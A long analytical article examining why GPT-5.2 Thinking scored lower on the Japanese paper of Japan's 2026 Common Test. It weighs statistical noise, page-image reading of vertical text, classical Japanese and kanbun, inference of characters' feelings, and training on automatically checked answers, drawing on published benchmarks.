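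This is only approximate because the items carry unequal marks. An 8-mark item affects the total four times as much as a 2-mark item, so a few large items have an outsized effect. If *w* is the number of marks for each item, the formula becomes √(p(1−p)Σw²)/Σw. For the Japanese paper, Σw is 200 and Σw² is 1,208, so the standard error is 5.2 points, about the same as for a paper with 33 equal items. Items on the same passage also depend on one another. A reader who mistakes the subject of a classical sentence may lose marks on two or three questions, which would make the true uncertainty larger still.

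The same calculation for geography gives 5.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then about 7.4 points, but the scores differ by only 1 point. On these assumptions, there is about a 55 percent chance that Japanese is really the weaker of the model's two subjects.

The evidence that Japanese is weaker in general than the model's other subjects is a little better, though not as strong as a list of scores makes it look. If the model had a 97 percent chance of getting each Japanese item right, in line with its overall result, it would lose 20 or more marks about 3 percent of the time, which seems to show that the low score was not due to chance.

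But the reporters singled out Japanese only after seeing all 15 scores, and any of the 15 could have been the lowest by bad luck. A model equally good at every subject would lose that much on at least one of 15 papers built like the Japanese one about 37 percent of the time. These figures depend on the assumed ability. If the model has a 98 percent chance of getting each item right, they fall to about 1 percent for Japanese alone and 13 percent for at least one of the 15. A real weakness in Japanese is therefore more likely than not, but this one set of scores can't establish it.

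### The model's losses beside the candidates'

A low score can also mean that the paper was hard. Japanese and geography differ slightly in this respect, because candidates averaged 58.2 percent in one and 61.9 in the other, according to the means that 旺文社 教育情報センター compiled. Dividing the share of marks that the model lost by the share that candidates lost allows for the difference:

| Subject | Lost by the model | Lost by candidates | Ratio |
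|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 10% | 41.8% | 0.24 |
| Geography | 9% | 38.1% | 0.24 |
| English | 3.5% | 41.3% | 0.08 |
| Japanese history | 3% | 37.7% | 0.08 |

The English figures combine reading and listening, since a 100-point paper marked in whole points cannot produce a score of 96.5. The model lost about a quarter as many points as the average candidate in both Japanese and geography, so the difference between those two subjects disappears on this measure. It lost about a twelfth as many in English and Japanese history.

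The gap between the two pairs looks large, but it also comes from very few answers. The 3 marks lost in Japanese history amount to one wrong answer. It is more accurate to say that GPT-5.2 Thinking had two relatively weak subjects, Japanese and geography, and that the scores can't establish which was weaker.

Japanese ranks above geography when the subjects are compared by the model's lead over the average candidate, which was 31.8 percentage points in Japanese and 29.1 in geography. Across all 15 subjects, the lead was about 39 points, according to Toyo Keizai. But this lead is a poor measure of weakness when the model's scores are near the maximum. In basic physics, the model got full marks and was still only 30.6 points ahead, because candidates averaged 69.4 percent.

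The ratio assumes that what is hard for teenagers is also hard for a model, and the mathematics results show that this can be badly wrong. Candidates averaged 47.2 percent on the first mathematics paper, and only 2.7 percent answered its hardest item correctly, yet LifePrompt recorded full marks for the model. The candidates' averages can show whether a paper was unusually hard for people, but they are little help in predicting how hard it should be for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

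Both weak scores were excellent by human standards. The model's 180 in Japanese and 91 in geography each fell in the top band of about 4 percent of candidates. In geography, that band began at 86.

The cram-school tutor who described the paper for 東洋経済オンライン scored 191, 11 marks more than the model, but may have made only one fewer error. No item is worth the 9 marks the tutor lost, so the tutor must have made at least two errors, while the model made at least three.

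### Would another run give the same result?

The standard error above estimates how much the score might vary with different questions. It does not measure how much the score would change if the same model took the same exam again, which depends on how consistent the model's answers are.

If the model misread the same three items every time, it would score 180 on every run, and the errors would reflect consistent faults in how it reads. If it instead always answered everything correctly except six 7-mark items, and got each of those right half the time, it would still lose about 20 marks on average. But in roughly a third of runs, it would miss two or fewer of the six and score at least 93 percent. In those runs, Japanese would no longer be its weakest subject unless the geography score had also changed. In another third of runs, it would miss four or more and score 86 percent or less, and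 Japanese would look like a serious weakness.

A single score of 90 percent fits either case, and LifePrompt's published result may come from one attempt.

The model got full marks in mathematics in LifePrompt's test but a lower score in Toyo Keizai's *AIも間違えた2026共通テストの問題* (2026), which is some evidence that results vary between testers. One mistake would be enough to explain the difference. The smallest items are worth 2 marks on the first mathematics paper and 1 on the second, so the two scores may have been very close.

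The disagreement may not be due to chance, because the two set-ups may have differed. This makes results from newspaper tests hard to compare. Jung (2026) acknowledged the problem in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, about a trial on South Korea's entrance exam in which timings, settings and tool use differed. Whatever the cause, one tester found errors in a subject where another had found none, and a similar change in Japanese could affect the ranking. An 8-mark item is worth 4 percent of the paper, four times the gap between Japanese and geography.

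## Was the difficulty in the Japanese language or in how the paper was given to the model?

GPT-5.2 Thinking may have lost marks in Japanese for reasons unrelated to literary judgement. It may have misread the printed page, it may work less well in Japanese than in English, or it may know too little classical Japanese and classical Chinese, which account for 90 of the paper's 200 marks. A general weakness in Japanese is the least likely explanation, because the model got full marks in other subjects whose questions are also in Japanese. Misreading is harder to rule out, because it isn't clear from press coverage of the January test whether LifePrompt entered the Japanese paper as typed text or as page images.

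### How a model reads a page

When a tester types in a question, the model receives the exact characters, but when the tester uploads a picture of the page, the model has to identify them from their shapes. Sasagawa, Kurita and Kawahara (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text*, explain that recent models use a vision encoder to convert the image into numerical features. A projection layer then turns those features into image tokens, which the language model can process alongside text. The model doesn't have to write out a transcript, so a misread character can cause a wrong answer without the misreading being visible. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 gives no such detail about its design, but the model probably works similarly.

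The layout of the Japanese paper creates many chances for error. The text runs vertically, in lines read from right to left. Difficult characters have small phonetic glosses beside them, and the phrases that the questions ask about have lines beside them. The kanbun part also has marks for word order.

If the image is too coarse, similar characters become hard to tell apart. For example, 未, the "not yet" character that kanbun readers read twice, differs from 末, "end", only in which of its two horizontal strokes is longer. A model can also read the lines in the wrong order or treat a gloss as part of the sentence. Kanbun marks are especially awkward because some of them look like ordinary characters. Typed on one line with its marks, the proverb about hearing and seeing becomes 百聞不レ如二一見一. The 二 and the last 一 show the reading order, while the first 一 is the word "one".

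Typed text avoids confusion between characters with similar strokes, but the layout can still cause problems. When Sasagawa and colleagues copied text from vertical PDFs, they had to put it in the correct reading order by hand. Losing the lines beside key phrases would probably matter less, because the examiners usually repeat the phrase in the question.

### How well do models read vertical Japanese?

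To measure the problem, Sasagawa and colleagues made 22,493 artificial pages. A language model wrote short texts about nouns from a Japanese dictionary, so the tested models could not have seen the texts in training. The researchers printed the texts in about 200 fonts, horizontally or vertically, with one to four blocks of text on a page. They asked models to transcribe 2,256 of the pages.

Their main measure was the character error rate, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, as a percentage of the true text's length. It can exceed 100% if the model adds a lot of text.

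| Model | Horizontal, one block | Vertical, one block | Vertical, two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 18.2% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8% | 112% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after extra training | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

GPT-5 made about ten times as many errors on the simplest vertical pages, those with one block, as on the matching horizontal ones. However, the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens per page, and it sometimes returned nothing. A blank transcript has an error rate of 100 percent, so blanks on about a fifth of the one-block vertical pages could account for nearly all of GPT-5's 21.3 percent error rate on them. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 did well on horizontal pages under the same limit, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it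 answers, did almost as badly on vertical ones.

The models also failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-VL sometimes read straight across the vertical lines and produced nonsense. The two OpenAI models partly followed the reading order but got more characters wrong than on horizontal pages. On one real page, a municipal notice about pensions, GPT-4.1 wrote fluent Japanese, but some of it did not match the page. In the exam, this kind of error would be more dangerous than obvious nonsense, because a model that replaced a phrase meaning "somewhere senses" with one for a stronger feeling could reason well and still choose the overstated option.

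That notice came from a second set of 100 pages taken from real PDFs, mostly from public-sector websites. No model's raw output had an error rate below 65 percent. These pages are messier than an exam paper, and the researchers accepted only one reading order even where several were reasonable, so the figure somewhat overstates the models' errors.

These results don't establish how well GPT-5.2 Thinking reads vertical text, because it is newer than GPT-5 and LifePrompt used the Thinking version, which reasons at much greater length. The bottom row of the table suggests that the weakness is easy to fix, since one pass through 17,991 artificial pages almost removed it from a small model. OpenAI may have made a similar improvement between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 90 percent in January, which would be very unlikely if it had misread one character in five throughout the paper.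 It therefore either read the pages far better than GPT-5 did in this experiment or received typed text.

### Does the same question get a worse answer as an image?

*JMMMU-Pro* (Miyai, Onohara and colleagues, 2025) directly tested GPT-5.2 on Japanese text in images, though its pages are not like those of the entrance exam. It gave models 1,320 multiple-choice questions in two forms. One had typed text with separate pictures, and the other combined the text and pictures in a single image that looked like an exam sheet, a whiteboard or a web page. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 84.47 percent on the first form and 83.33 percent on the second, a net loss of 15 questions. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.77 to 87.04 percent, and some open models lost far more, up to 23 percentage points.

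GPT-5.2 can therefore read ordinary Japanese in pictures with little loss. But most of these questions are short, and the benchmark does not test long vertical passages.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, on English tasks given as typed text or as images. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 92.33 percent with text and 90.93 percent with images. The gap was larger on SQuAD v2, which is closer to a reading exam because it asks questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5.2 scored 97.50 percent when the whole task was typed, 85.50 percent when only the instructions were typed, and 71.69 percent when the whole task was in the image. On questions about scientific papers, it did better with images of the pages (77.25 percent) than with text (51.92 percent). Sun and colleagues think this is because models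 are trained on so many PDF pages.

These results vary too much to predict the effect on the Japanese paper. The model would lose about 2 marks out of 200 if its loss were as small as in JMMMU-Pro, and more than 50 if it were as large as on the Wikipedia passages. Its actual loss was 20 marks.

Sun and colleagues also examined 4,195 errors to find out why images lowered scores. Their main explanation is that models reasoned less when the question was an image, producing outputs 5 to 19 times shorter than for text. A model could therefore read every character on the page correctly and still reason less about a story than if it had received the story as text.

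This makes the press accounts harder to interpret. If the model misread characters, it should make errors where one small detail decides the answer, such as in the kanji items that open the essay part or the marked phrases in kanbun. Reduced reasoning should instead cause errors on questions with several steps, including questions about feelings. The TV Asahi account would therefore also fit an input problem, if that problem reduced the model's reasoning.

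Reduced reasoning may have affected GPT-5.2 Thinking less than other models. *TokenSwap* (2026), an experiment in which images replaced some of the words in a question, found a smaller gap between text and images in models that reason before answering. LifePrompt's model was also much slower than its rivals, so it probably did not skip its reasoning. Sun and colleagues may have used a lower reasoning setting, because their GPT-5.2 scored 81.25 percent on GPQA Diamond from typed text, about 11 points below OpenAI's own result. So the large drop they found on the Wikipedia passages may not apply to LifePrompt's test.

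Turning the images into text first helps less than one would expect. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), 18 models scored an average of 15.2 percentage points lower when text-only questions were presented as images, and converting the images to text with separate software did not remove the gap. A transcript can have nearly every character right and still lose the layout that shows how the parts belong together.

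The scores in other subjects are mixed evidence. The model's two weakest subjects were Japanese, which has vertical pages, and geography, where it struggled with coloured maps. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had trouble with the visual features of a page. But it got full marks in mathematics and chemistry, which also use diagrams and special notation. It also got full marks in mathematics on the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University exams, which, according to 황, LifePrompt entered as images. So page images alone are not enough to cause errors, although those mathematics papers had no long vertical passages.

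### Is the model worse in Japanese than in English?

GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in politics and economy, where candidates have to compare written sources. This counts against Satoshi Endo's suggestion that the model is generally poor at organising information in Japanese. Such a weakness should have lost it marks across the exam, because every paper except English is essentially in Japanese. It scored 97 percent in English reading, according to Dong-A Ilbo, but that paper is for foreign-language learners and is a much easier test of comprehension than the Japanese one.

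Translated knowledge tests suggest a small gap at most. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 89.6 percent on MMMLU, the translated version of MMLU, which is 2.7 percentage points below the score Sun and colleagues measured on the English questions. That would be about 5 marks on a 200-mark paper. The comparison is rough. The MMMLU score is an average that includes languages with far less written material than Japanese, such as Yoruba, so the gap for Japanese alone may be smaller. But OpenAI used the highest reasoning setting for MMMLU, and the English score might have been higher under the same conditions.

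GPT-5.2 showed no sign of a weakness in Japanese material on the typed questions in Miyai and colleagues' benchmark either. It scored 83.61 percent on 720 questions translated from an English benchmark and 85.50 percent on 600 questions written for Japanese, on subjects such as Japanese art and history. The gap was wider on the image versions, where it scored 79.17 and 88.33 percent. The two groups cover different subjects, so these results don't prove that the model is better in Japanese, but they make it hard to blame the lost marks on unfamiliarity with Japanese culture.

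A model may also reason in a different language from the question, which could affect its answer. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *2026 대학수학능력시험 수학 영역에서의 대규모 언어모델 평가*, tested 24 models on 46 questions from the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam. They kept the questions in Korean but gave the instructions in either Korean or English. The effect of the instruction language varied with model size. The only perfect score, by GPT-5 Codex, came with typed questions and Korean instructions, so the best model did not need English. They also cite earlier studies in which English prompts usually gave more accurate and more stable results.

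In the same study, more reasoning raised the GPT-5 family's score from 82.6 to 100 but used 4.5 times as many tokens. A low reasoning setting could therefore have lowered the model's score in any language, and LifePrompt did not report which setting it used.

Mathematics is a poor guide to how language affects the reading of a story, because an equation means the same in Korean and English. In the question about the boy and his mother, a model that worked in English might reduce *dokoka de kanjitotte iru* to "senses", dropping the word for "somewhere", and so accept the overstated option. A weakness this narrow would cause errors on finely worded questions about the essay and the story but not in chemistry or politics. That fits the reported errors much better than a general weakness in Japanese does.

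### Classical Japanese and kanbun

Models learn the meanings of words and endings largely from examples, and there are far fewer examples of classical Japanese than of modern Japanese. The classical text available also covers several stages of the language. A tutoring prompt in *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively* (2026), a paper on language models as tutors of premodern Japanese, lists Old, Early Middle, Medieval and Early Modern Japanese. A word's meaning can change between stages, and the modern meaning is usually by far the most common in training text. A model that has seen too few classical examples should therefore tend to choose modern meanings, as with the fluttering heart in the *Genji* item.

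Omitted subjects are different because one mistake can lead to others. A model that attributes the first verb in a scene to the wrong person may attribute the next few to that person too, and then misunderstand why the characters are upset. Its errors would then cluster on one passage.

There are direct measurements for kanbun, although data are scarce here too. *Kanbun-LM* (Wang, Shimizu and Kawahara, 2023) introduced the first dataset that pairs classical Chinese with its Japanese reading, with about 3,400 sentences, all from poems. *Translation via Annotation* (Li and Cao, 2025) introduced a dataset of 9,292 sentences from a wider range of works, but it contains only about 95,000 characters.

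Li and Cao treat the word-order marks as a small program. The reader sets marked characters aside on a stack and later takes back the most recent one first. In the proverb, the reader says "hundred hearings", sets aside "not" and then "equal", and says "one look". The reader then says "equal" and finally "not", which gives the Japanese order.

Because the marks work like a stack, they can't produce every possible order. They can express 20 of the 24 orders of four characters, but only 3,618 of the 40,320 orders of eight, or about 9 percent. This should help a model that understands the system, because it rules out most wrong answers in a long sentence.

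GPT-5.2 did badly at writing the marks. Li and Cao gave it unmarked sentences and compared the resulting order with the correct one, character by character. It scored 49.86 out of 100 for exact matches, against 90.49 for Gemini 3 Pro and 94.91 for a small model they had trained for the task. Adding examples to the prompt did not improve GPT-5.2's score. The sample was small, either 100 sentences (according to the text) or 50 (according to the heading of the results).

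The gap was much smaller when the models translated the sentences directly into Japanese. On BLEU, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference, GPT-5.2 scored 59.70, Gemini 69.09 and the trained model 62.50. Li and Cao caution that the translations came from a public website and may have been in the large models' training data. When they worked out the marks from Gemini's translations instead of using the marks it wrote, its score for exact matches rose to 93.72. A model can apparently put a Japanese sentence in the right order without being able to write the notation.

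The exam mostly tests the first skill, and candidates never have to write the marks themselves. GPT-5.2's weakness would most likely show in a question about a phrase printed without marks. The weakness could have lowered its score more if the marks were lost when LifePrompt entered the paper, because the model would then have had to work out the order of the whole passage.

The kanbun results are only indirect evidence about classical Japanese. The Japanese readings do use classical endings. But about two thirds of Li and Cao's sentences have fewer than ten characters, so they hardly test whether a model can keep track of unnamed people through a long scene.

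If old language was the main problem, the wrong answers should be concentrated in the last two parts of the paper. The reported errors about feelings fit this explanation less well, since most such questions concern the modern story. They don't rule it out, because examiners can ask about feelings in a classical tale too. Nikkei could use its own results to check the kanbun explanation. If that explanation is right, Gemini should have done better than GPT-5.2 on questions about word order, despite its lower overall score.

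### A test that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is to give the model the same questions as typed text, as page images and in English translation. Pyeon and colleagues did part of this with the Korean mathematics exam and found that typed text gave better results than images. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) adds a useful fourth version, in which the model copies the text from the image and then answers from that copy.

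The tester would keep the reasoning setting, tools and instructions the same throughout. Someone would check the typed version against the printed page and use a fixed notation for glosses, marked phrases and kanbun marks. The wrong answers should then differ according to their cause:

| Cause of an error | Typed Japanese | Page image | Model's own copy | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread characters | right | wrong | wrong | right |
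| Less reasoning about images | right | wrong | right | right |
| Weakness in modern Japanese | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Misjudgement of the story | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A fifth version, with the same text printed horizontally, would show whether the direction of the writing was to blame for misread characters.

The English version needs the most care. Translators should not see the answer key, because they might unintentionally make the correct option clearer. A few good English readers should then take the translated test to check that the keyed answers are still the best ones. Kanji items can't be translated, and an English translation would give away much of the classical part. For example, a translator of the *Genji* sentence has to write "one woman" or "she", which rules out the option about the emperor. English is therefore a fair test only for the roughly 100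 marks in the three modern parts that don't come from kanji items.

One pass through the paper would not be enough to tell whether the form of the input mattered. Suppose the model missed five questions as images, answered all five correctly as typed text and did no worse on any other question. If the form of the input made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The chance of all five changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent. With three changed answers, it would be 25 percent. Since the January model probably made three to five errors in total, even a perfect result with typed text could be luck.

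Repeated runs would show which errors recur, but the tester would also need more questions. Earlier exams are a poor source because the model may have seen the answers in training. The make-up sitting of the 2026 exam is better because it has different questions and candidates sat it after OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

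## Why might questions about characters' feelings be hard for a model?

According to J-CAST's account of the TV Asahi programme, GPT-5.2 Thinking missed questions about characters' feelings. If so, the model may have misjudged a feeling that the writer only implied, or it may have understood the scene but chosen an option that a good reader could defend and the examiners did not mark as correct. Its training could explain misjudgements, because AI companies can give a model far more automatic practice in mathematics than in reading fiction. Published research provides slightly more support for occasional misjudgement, but nearly all of it concerns other models and texts in English.

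### Working out a feeling from a scene

Sometimes a passage names the character's feeling, as with "glad" in the invented item about the boy and his mother, but in fiction readers more often have to infer it from the situation. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) calls the first task emotion recognition and the second emotion reasoning, and points out that a model can seem to reason about emotions when it is only picking up emotional words. Suppose a novelist wrote only that the boy glanced at the closed violin case and asked his mother to play cards. To name his feeling, a reader would have to think about what he wants from her and how much of her unhappiness he has noticed.

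Characters in novels also misread one another, know only part of what the others think, and mean more than they say. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that fiction contains more of these patterns than most other text, which would make it both valuable for training models and hard for them to read.

Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel "theory of mind", and researchers have tested models for it with short stories and dialogues. In *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (2025), ten people averaged 77.7 percent on questions about characters' beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions. Some models, notably OpenAI's GPT-4o, did better than the people on questions about a single scene, but models fell behind on questions about how a character's state changed from one scene to the next. The researchers suspect the single scenes were easier because the text stated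 the characters' mental states fairly openly. Endo's story depends on such a change, because the boy's gladness makes little sense unless the reader remembers the time when his mother was too absorbed in her violin to answer him.

*ToMATO* (2025) had language models play characters in conversation and put their hidden thoughts into words, then tested whether other models could infer those thoughts. The models scored lower than people. Desires were fairly easy for them to infer and knowledge was hard. They also did worse with introverted, disagreeable or neurotic characters, who are fairly common in serious fiction. Because AI models produced the hidden thoughts, inferring them may be a slightly different skill from reading a human writer's characters.

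These tests mostly involved models older than GPT-5.2 Thinking, and many of those models answered without reasoning first. It seems natural to expect that reasoning would help. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and found no consistent benefit. Two of the pairs they compared were:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o (no reasoning) | o3 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
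|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM: beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels deep | 60.7% | 74.7% | 69.4% | 54.9% |
| ToMATO: thoughts behind a conversation | 82.2% | 81.7% | 78.2% | 74.9% |
| ToMBench: a broad range of mental states, including emotions | 79.7% | 81.8% | 76.3% | 80.1% |

On HiToM, more reasoning even seemed to lower scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3 percent at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex questions of this kind.

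The set-up may explain part of that result. The researchers limited most models to 2,048 tokens of output, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM peaked at that length, so the limit may have cut some of them short. This would also help explain why a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 48.1 to 70.6 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

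HiToM is also a poor substitute for a short story because its questions, puzzles about who believes what about whom, with characters who lie, are closer to logic than to literature. On the other two benchmarks, changing the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to o3's performance, so the long time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on the exam probably did not lower its Japanese score.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that training reasoning models on checkable answers makes their existing ability to infer mental states more reliable, without giving them new ways to reason. It also reports that models do much better on tests of this ability than they did two years earlier. A weakness measured in GPT-4o may therefore be much smaller in GPT-5.2.

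Tests of this kind on Japanese prose fiction are hard to find. *NARU* (2026) covers implied feelings and intentions in Japanese stories, but in long videos. One of its categories is *aizuchi*, the short sounds a listener makes to signal agreement, surprise or just attention. In a video, a model can use the listener's face and tone to tell these apart, but a novel provides only the surrounding words. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can find the passage that supports a critic's claim about literature in English, and warns that its results may not hold for other literary traditions.

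### Close reading by models and experts

In literary questions, candidates have to judge characters' states of mind and also why a writer chose a certain image or what effect a description has. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *KRISTEVA*, built a benchmark for this second skill from 49 student essays in an introductory university course on classical literature. They kept the essays with good marks and used AI models to turn them into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. Some questions involve finding a stylistic feature, such as a metaphor, and the hardest involve connecting it with the work's historical or literary background.

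The best of 19 models, the fairly small Phi-4, scored 69.7 percent; guessing would have scored about 25. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered samples of the questions and scored 61.5, 65.4 and 74.7 percent, so Phi-4 would have come second among them. Sui and colleagues stress that people did better on 10 of the 11 question types. But for each type they compared the best model with the highest-scoring student, and some students answered so few questions of a type that they scored 0 or 100 percent.

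The exception was questions about a feature's effect on the reader, where the best models scored 75.6 percent and the best student 71.4. These are probably the closest to the Common Test's questions about the effect of a description, so the result is little evidence that models are bad at those. But the comparison may favor the models. An AI model wrote most of the wrong options, which could make them easier for other models to spot, and two of the students said they had trouble getting used to multiple choice.

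The newest evidence is less favourable to the models. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions in English by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. The models had to write their answers, and experts marked them against an ideal answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model than GPT-5.2, scored 59.9. Across all 17 models, the average was 48.1 percent for questions about the logical relations between statements and 35.1 for literary analysis. Both averages include small models and two that had not yet been trained to answer questions, so the gap between the averages is more informative than their level.

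One of the questions, about a character's feelings, quotes Othello's speech about Desdemona that starts "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions. The speech doesn't show any, because Othello has no suspicions at this point in the play, and "wretch" was a term of great tenderness in Elizabethan English. A model that knows the plot may supply the jealousy from memory, just as a reader who knew all of Endo's story might choose the option about the boy's contempt for an ordinary life. Foster and colleagues often saw models make this mistake, accepting a familiar interpretation without checking it against the words of the passage.

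With GPT-5.6 Sol as the marker, the literary answers averaged 83.7 percent for relevance, 36.9 for accuracy and 27.6 for how fully they covered the ideal answer. The models mostly wrote about the right subject but left out much of what the experts wanted. Omissions matter less in the Common Test, because the examiners write out the complete statement and the candidate only has to recognise it. The low mark for accuracy is more worrying, but it is hard to judge how low it really is because no outside expert sat the test to provide a human score for comparison.

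### When a reader could defend another answer

A model could also read a scene well and still lose marks. Two readers may agree on everything that happens in a story but disagree about which of a character's feelings matters most. Japanese examiners settle such cases by the convention that an answer must rest on the passage alone. In the notes on its sample Japanese questions, KOSEN (2025), Japan's network of technical colleges, describes the skill as working out characters' feelings, and how they change, from what the text contains. A reading based on life experience, the rest of the book or the author's biography doesn't count unless the passage also supports it.

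Osaka Ohtani University gives an example in the notes on its entrance exam, which used a story by the French writer Valery Larbaud and asked why a schoolgirl liked being scolded. Near the end of the passage, the girl recalls that she liked it because she liked the taste of tears she had held back. An option about revenge also looks right, because she seems to enjoy a little revenge on her teacher, but the university explains that the revenge is a result of the scolding, not the reason she liked it.

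Under the convention, the girl's own statement determines the answer, even though a psychologist might reasonably think that revenge was part of the pleasure. A candidate who stops at the first plausible motive loses the marks. This kind of error is hard to classify because choosing the option about revenge is both an intelligent guess about a person and a failure to read to the end.

The convention helps less when the text contains no such statement. The examiners then have to judge which feeling the details support best, and they can be wrong. In 2018, candidates and commentators objected to a question in the geography section of the Center Test about the setting and language of the Moomin stories by the Finnish author Tove Jansson. According to The Japan Times' *University entrance exam question Moomins series leaves Japanese students bewildered* (2018), the answer key gave Finland and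 Finnish, although the stories never make the setting clear. The examiners seem to have gone beyond the text. But the question was about a place, not a character's feelings, so it shows only that a national exam's answer key can be disputed.

The examiners ask only what the few pages given to candidates support. A novelist who rejected the official answer to a question about their own story would not prove it wrong, because the novelist also remembers what they meant and what happens in the rest of the book.

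Teachers and scholars in Japan disagree about how well literature suits this format. 内田 (2012) titled an article *文学の試験問題に、正答はあるのか* ("Do exam questions on literature have a correct answer?"). *テスト的思考法* ("Test-style thinking"), an essay on teaching, accepts that a test has to aim for one clear and objective answer, but warns that teachers who constantly write tests may start to treat literature as if it contained only questions with such answers. 福田, who has trained Japanese teachers at Hosei University, describes the opposite complaint, that what students learn from a literary work depends too much on their teacher's reading of it. 木村 credits the examiners of the old Center Test with long experience of writing good multiple-choice questions, but argues that universities should reconsider whether they can trust the quality of the Common Test's questions.

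Expert readers can disagree about multiple-choice questions on literature. In Sui and colleagues' study, agreement between pairs of doctoral students ranged from 0.52 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the wrong options, because an AI model wrote them after the course instructor had checked only that less reasonable options were possible for each correct answer. Part of it also seems to come from how the students were trained, since the lowest figure was for two students in different departments, English and Classics, while the two Classics students agreed more often.

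The Common Test's story items were probably less open to dispute than those questions. On each of the seven, most candidates chose the keyed answer. That makes eccentric keys unlikely, although it doesn't prove the keys were right, since candidates spend years learning the examiners' conventions. Three of the seven keys, on a paper that hundreds of thousands of people take, would have to be doubtful for defensible choices to account for all 20 marks the model lost. One doubtful key is much more plausible, and it would explain 6 or 7 of those marks.

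Someone with the model's answers could fairly easily check whether a wrong answer was still a defensible reading by giving several literature teachers the passage and the options without the key. The answer would be defensible if a fair number of them chose it too, but if almost none did, the model probably misread the scene.

### Training on answers that a program can check

AI companies train reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used a common version of this method, called GRPO, on mathematics problems. In outline, it works like this:

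1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known answer and gives a reward *r* of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group, using (*r* − mean) / standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
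4. The program adjusts the model so that the steps in the solutions with positive scores become more likely and the steps in the others less likely.
5. The process repeats with many other problems.

A company can check answers to a huge number of problems this way because nobody has to read the working. Mathematics suits the method well because the result is often a single number. An essay on why Suguro resents his father has no final answer that a program could compare with a key.

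A company could use another AI model to judge such essays, but the judge might reward the wrong things. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones. Collectively, the AI judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. Seven human readers preferred it in only 55.2 percent of their votes, with individual rates ranging from 36.7 to 80 percent. A model that learned from these judges would get better at writing what they prefer, without necessarily getting better at writing about people.

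This explanation has a weak point, because the Common Test is multiple-choice. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key as easily as it can check a number, so a company could use literature questions for automatic training too. OpenAI does not disclose what share of GPT-5.2's training came from each subject, and the training may well have included some literature questions.

Multiple-choice questions have a drawback for this kind of training. A model that guesses among five options earns the reward one time in five, and training then reinforces whatever poor reasoning led to the guess. Lucky guesses are very rare on AIME, an American mathematics competition, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

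A model can also learn to work from the options instead of the text. When Gong and colleagues removed the options from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B improved markedly. Their written reasoning showed that they had been looking for the most plausible option rather than working out the answer. This would be risky on the Common Test, because the examiners write the wrong options to look plausible.

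Good literature questions also take longer to write than arithmetic problems, because someone has to choose a passage and write options that are tempting but clearly wrong. Sui and colleagues used AI models to help make over a thousand questions from a few dozen essays, so this is probably becoming less of an obstacle.

Practice in mathematics could still improve a model's reading if the benefits carried over. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models with extra training for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. They then trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, in different ways on mathematics alone. Some versions learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and another learned from rewards for correct answers:

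| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Tasks that need little reasoning | CoQA: questions about passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 45.7% | 10.0% |
| Imitating detailed solutions | 49.8% | 21.1% | 1.7% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 53.8% | 53.2% | 28.2% |

Imitation therefore narrowed the model, while the method that people sometimes blame for narrow models kept it broad. Some of the large gain on CoQA may have little to do with reading, because a model that scores 10 percent on simple questions about a passage has probably not learned to give its answers in the expected form. None of the tasks involved literary interpretation.

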